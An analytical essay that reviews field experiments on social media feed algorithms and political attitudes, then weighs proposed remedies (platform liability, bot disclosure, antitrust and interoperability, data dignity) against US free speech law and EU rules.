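The first very large experiments on social media feeds found little effect on users' political views. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right*, the change had no measurable effect on political attitudes among the Facebook users. *Science* published the work in 2023, along with a study of reshared posts. That study's title, as listed in *Open Platform Field Experiments*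 (2026), states that reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

Both studies needed Meta's cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the platform's cooperation, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, as distinct from disagreement with their policies. Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted a batch of 35 posts, five of them ads, each time X's "For You" feed loaded, and sent the text to the researchers' server. A classifier picked out the political posts, and a language model identified those that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The server then moved those posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

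The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. Seeing less of the hostile material made people feel warmer toward the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder, by a little over two points in each case on a 100-point scale. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Two points is a small change for one person, but the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the country.

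In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change, which may explain why Meta's users hardly changed.

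The accounts that people follow seem to explain the difference. PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* reports that X's algorithm favored conservative posts and political activists and showed fewer posts from news organizations. Users began following some of those activists, and University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* says they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. The Meta experiment removed the algorithm for people who had already used it, often for years, so it tested whether removing a ranked feed undoes its effects. A null result there doesn't show that the feed never had any effect.

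This finding also makes it harder to separate the algorithm's influence from the audience's choices. The algorithm shows people an activist's posts, but they choose to follow the activist, and from then on even a chronological feed includes those posts. The shift toward conservative opinions may be particular to X in 2023. The experiment doesn't show whether the algorithm favored conservative posts because they got more engagement or because someone at the company wanted it to. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in opinions on current issues but no effect on party identification or affective polarization, perhaps because seven weeks is too short, or because they changed the whole ranking while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the most hostile posts.

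*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared social media platforms' default ranking with five alternatives, using 9,386 adult users recruited between July and October 2024. Four of the alternatives aimed to reduce polarization, for example by showing people posts that challenge political stereotypes, and the fifth added news. The paper's subtitle gives the main result as "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". This counts against the bleakest reading of Hayes, that a company must lose its audience if it gives up divisive posts. It suggests that platforms have some freedom to choose how they rank posts, although a company competing with TikTok for users' time might not risk a change.

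None of these experiments can compare a society that has algorithmic feeds with one that doesn't. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, politicians still write posts to suit the ordinary algorithm, journalists still cover whatever is spreading, and the participants still talk to friends whose feeds are unchanged. Those influences reach the treatment and control groups alike, so they cancel out in the comparison. If feeds have changed politics mainly by changing how candidates and reporters behave, an experiment on individual users would miss most of the effect. The experiments could also overstate the effect, since a shift that appears after ten days may fade, as most of the effect of AI persuasion did.

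Companies can change the feed for everyone at once. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three such changes: a 2016 update that favored friends and family, a 2018 update that favored conversation, and a 2021 update that demoted news and civic content. The study reports an "immediate, massive, and sustained" effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds. But it measures what people saw, not what they came to believe. It also had no unaffected group for comparison, because Facebook made each change for all its users.

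## Proposed remedies and their conflict with free speech

Among Illing's guests, Harari wants companies to be liable for what their algorithms promote and bots to identify themselves. Doctorow wants to break the power of monopolies, and Lanier wants a different business model for the internet. Harari's two proposals regulate speech most directly, so they are the hardest to reconcile with *The Paradox of Democracy*, which argues that no one can make open debate safe and that the old gatekeepers have lost their authority.

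### Liability for what an algorithm promotes

Harari told Illing that companies should answer for what their algorithms spread, but not for what their users say. A person who posts a lie is responsible for it, but showing it to millions of people is the company's choice, which Harari compares to a newspaper editor choosing the front page. His main example in *Nexus* is Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms promoted hatred of the Rohingya minority in the years before the army's 2017 campaign against them. He argues that the algorithms could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes instead.

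American law makes this difficult. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms immunity from claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of other people's content. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a woman killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris argued that YouTube lost this immunity when it recommended the group's videos. The Supreme Court declined to decide the point in May 2023. *A No-Decision Decision*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that this left in place the lower-court rulings that protected recommendations.

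The Court's July 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, much as an editor does. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behavior.

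Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used that reasoning against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued because her ten-year-old daughter died attempting the "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. In the challenge, people choke themselves until they pass out. The judges held that if TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, Section 230 doesn't cover them, because it protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. The court's distinction between a platform's recommendations and other people's speech is very close to Harari's.

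Not all other courts have agreed. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the appeals court in Richmond rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalize the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, reasoning that ranking posts is part of publishing them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the appeals court in San Francisco let California enforce most of a law restricting personalized feeds for children, and said that whether a feed is the company's own speech depends on how it works. Companies have an interest in keeping the matter unsettled, because they can then call ranking their own speech when a state tries to regulate it and other people's speech when a parent sues.

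Harari's comparison with an editor also helps the companies, because American editors have a constitutional right to choose what goes on their front page. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. Editors are liable for specific wrongs such as libel, but most false political claims are legal in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court protected a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor. Ending the immunity for recommendations would therefore help people like the girl's mother, who can show an injury and a video. It would do much less about false stories on vaccines or vote counting that injure no one in particular.

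Under a liability rule, judges and juries would decide case by case, after the event, what a company should have known was false or dangerous. That is safer than giving the job to a ministry, but companies would have to guess the verdicts in advance. The easiest way to avoid lawsuits would be to demote anything that might bring one, including true accusations against people who can afford lawyers. When Congress removed part of platforms' legal immunity in 2018 to fight sex trafficking, Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section rather than risk the rest of its service.

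So liability could make corporate legal departments the new gatekeepers. They would lack the authority that editors used to have, because people who distrust a platform would probably take a demoted post as proof that the platform was hiding something.

A rule about how feeds are designed doesn't require anyone to judge which posts are true or reliable. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ranking posts that doesn't use a profile of the user. But few people change default settings, and in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching the algorithm off had little effect on opinions.

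### The Supreme Court's caution and the history of free speech

On 24 April 2026, Illing talked to Ian Millhiser, who covers the Supreme Court for Vox, about why the Court treats the internet so cautiously. Vox Media contrasts this with the Court's eagerness to reshape schools, healthcare and civil rights law. A month earlier, Millhiser had argued in Vox's *The Supreme Court is scared it’s going to break the internet* (2026) that this caution is a good thing. He quoted Justice Elena Kagan, who said at an oral argument that she and her colleagues "are not like the nine greatest experts on the internet."

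*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* prompted his article. Record companies used software to trace illegal copying to particular internet addresses, then sued Cox, an internet provider, for not disconnecting enough of the customers involved. One address can serve a household, a coffee shop or a hospital, so disconnecting it punishes people who copied nothing. All nine justices agreed to throw out a verdict of $1 billion. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the majority also seemingly rejected the test that many courts had used, under which a company was liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. *Getting Online Copyright Right* explains that a company is still liable if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it.

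*Cox* is a copyright case and doesn't change Section 230, but a similar standard for feeds would defeat most of the lawsuits Harari has in mind, since platforms rarely set out to spread a particular lie. It helps his argument that TikTok chooses the next video, whereas Cox carried whatever its customers asked for. The justices haven't been consistent about how much that difference matters. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which they decided on the same day as *Gonzalez*, they described recommendation algorithms as "agnostic" about content. Fourteen months later, the majority in *Moody* compared some of the same companies to editors.

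The Court's caution also has exceptions. In 2025 it upheld a law that forced ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, and a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. It seems more cautious when a private lawsuit could change the whole internet than when legislators have written a specific rule. If so, Harari's proposal would have a better chance as a narrow statute than as a new reading of Section 230.

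The Princeton historian Fara Dabhoiwala, Illing's guest on 15 September 2025, questions how old and how universal the American idea of free speech is. In his book *What Is Free Speech?* (2025), he traces the modern political version to *Cato's Letters*, newspaper essays that John Trenchard and Thomas Gordon published in London in the 1720s. He presents them as partisan journalists whose theory suited their own interests and barely dealt with lies. He contrasts the First Amendment, which simply forbids Congress to abridge free speech, with the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which let citizens speak and print freely but held them responsible for abusing that freedom.

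Harari's rule would fit the French tradition. If Dabhoiwala is right, the objection that it violates free speech rests partly on the law of one country, the United States, where courts made that law much more protective of speech in the twentieth century. But somebody still has to define abuse. The American Sedition Act of 1798 punished only false and malicious writing about the government, accepted truth as a defense and left the verdict to juries, yet Federalist prosecutors used it against newspaper editors who supported Thomas Jefferson. A law against falsehood can include safeguards and still serve the party in power, and Gershberg and Illing see this danger in any attempt to exclude charlatans.

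### Making bots identify themselves

Harari's second proposal is to bar bots from human conversation unless they identify themselves. He answers the free speech objection by arguing that free speech is a human right and bots aren't human. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* summarizes his conversation with Bengio, a computer scientist, in which Harari compared fake humans with fake money and suggested similar laws against both.

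This proposal fits the argument of *The Paradox of Democracy* much better than the liability rule does, because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a statement is true. A demagogue could still speak, but could not use thousands of fake supporters to spread the message.

Harari's answer slightly oversimplifies American law, under which speech rights belong to listeners as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The people who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights, even though the foreign governments that sent it did not. Someone who runs a bot may also be using it to speak, as an author uses a printer. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that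 early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. A complete ban on political bots would be vulnerable in court, but Harari needs only a duty to label them, which is much less restrictive.

The EU already has such a duty. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design any system that interacts directly with people to make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Systems that the law authorizes for detecting and investigating crime are exempt. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote.

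These rules work best on identifiable companies, which will label their customer service chatbots. A covert influence operation will not label its output, and it can train its own small open model to be persuasive.

The weak point of these remedies is detecting AI. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a person and a machine for five minutes and say which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5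 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona.

If neither readers nor moderators can recognize a bot from what it writes, platforms have to look for other signs, such as accounts that share a network address or post at the same moments, or else ask people to prove that they are human. Engineers have proposed credentials that would prove this without revealing a name, but someone has to issue them and could refuse or lose track of them. A dissident, or a worker complaining about an employer, may not want to trust any issuer. The comparison with money fails here because a central bank can define a genuine banknote by printing them all, while no institution is in that position with people.

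Labels would also do less against persuasion than Harari hopes. Many voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments moved toward the candidate the AI argued for, even though they knew it was an AI. Labels do protect people's sense of how many others agree with them. An argument may be just as good when a machine makes it, but a hundred machines posing as people make an unpopular view look popular.

### Doctorow on monopoly and the freedom to leave

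Doctorow's remedies, which Illing calls "structural fixes" in his introduction for Vox, don't require anyone to judge what is true or who is human. He wants governments to block mergers and break up companies that already dominate their markets. He also wants users to have a right to interoperability, so they can leave a platform without losing touch with their friends. Someone who moved from Facebook to a smaller service could still exchange posts with people on Facebook, much as people can change phone companies and still call the same numbers. And he wants platforms to deliver posts from the accounts users follow rather than whatever earns the company more.

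American antitrust rulings have been mixed for Doctorow. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but a year later he let it keep its Chrome browser and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg rejected the Federal Trade Commission's case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He found that Meta did not currently have a monopoly, largely because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. This is a problem for Doctorow because the market had changed by the time a case about a 2012 merger reached judgment.

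Interoperability addresses lock-in more directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to connect with smaller messaging services that ask, but doesn't require the same of social networks. In the United States, Doctorow blames the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which can make it a crime to bypass a digital lock even for a legitimate purpose, and so deters engineers from building connections that a platform doesn't want. The main practical difficulty is privacy, because a person who moves to a new service takes along messages and photos from friends who never agreed to trust that service.

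Making it easier to leave a platform wouldn't make debate calmer either. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, adopted Mastodon's free software in 2019, and Mastodon's developers could not stop it. Many Mastodon servers refused to connect to Gab, so their users didn't have to see it, but Gab kept running. Letting each community choose its own connections is a reasonable compromise for anyone who accepts that openness can't be made safe. But *The Paradox of Democracy* implies that a system open to more people is also open to more demagogues. Doctorow's measures would reduce a few companies' power over public debate, which is a separate problem from the quality of that debate.

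### Lanier's new business model

Illing mentions the need for "a new business model for the internet" in his introduction to the Lanier interview, as it appears on QOSHE. Lanier explains his proposal, data dignity, in his essay *There Is No AI* (2023). People now give their data away in return for free search and social networks. Because users pay nothing and a few platforms take over the market, he argues, "the only remaining business is the hawking of influence." Under data dignity, companies would pay people for what they contribute.

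For AI, the scheme follows from Lanier's view that a model is a collaboration among the people whose work trained it. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes a mechanism for calculating how much specific inputs influenced each result. If a chatbot's answer relied heavily on a few people's writing, the system would name them and the company could pay them. Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl prefer this to a universal basic income. In a passage quoted in *As AI eliminates jobs, a way to keep people financially afloat* (2023), they warn that funding a basic income from a national wealth fund would put much wealth "under central, national control", which would concentrate power, as mass poverty would.

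Calculating the payments is the hard part. According to the same article, Lanier admits that even researchers who favor data dignity can't agree on how to disentangle what a model has absorbed. An answer in ordinary English depends slightly on each of an enormous number of texts, and much of the credit may belong to no one in particular. The payments could also be small. If companies split $10 billion a year equally among a billion contributors, each would get $10. Paying only the most influential contributors would make each payment larger, but it would also encourage people to write whatever models are likely to absorb, much as website owners now write for search engines.

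In *We Should Be Paid To Not Interact With the Internet*, Hibbard (2019) objected to an earlier version of the plan. He argued that paying people for their data encourages them to spend more time online, especially those who have lost their jobs to AI, and so gives a system meant to control society more data for predicting their behavior. He would rather companies be completely transparent about how their AI systems work.

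Even a perfect system of payment would leave advertising in place unless companies also found another source of income. Subscriptions are the obvious alternative, and they would give platforms less reason to constantly grab attention. But they would also shut out people who can't pay. Free platforms did much to give ordinary citizens a mass audience, so charging for them would make public debate less open.
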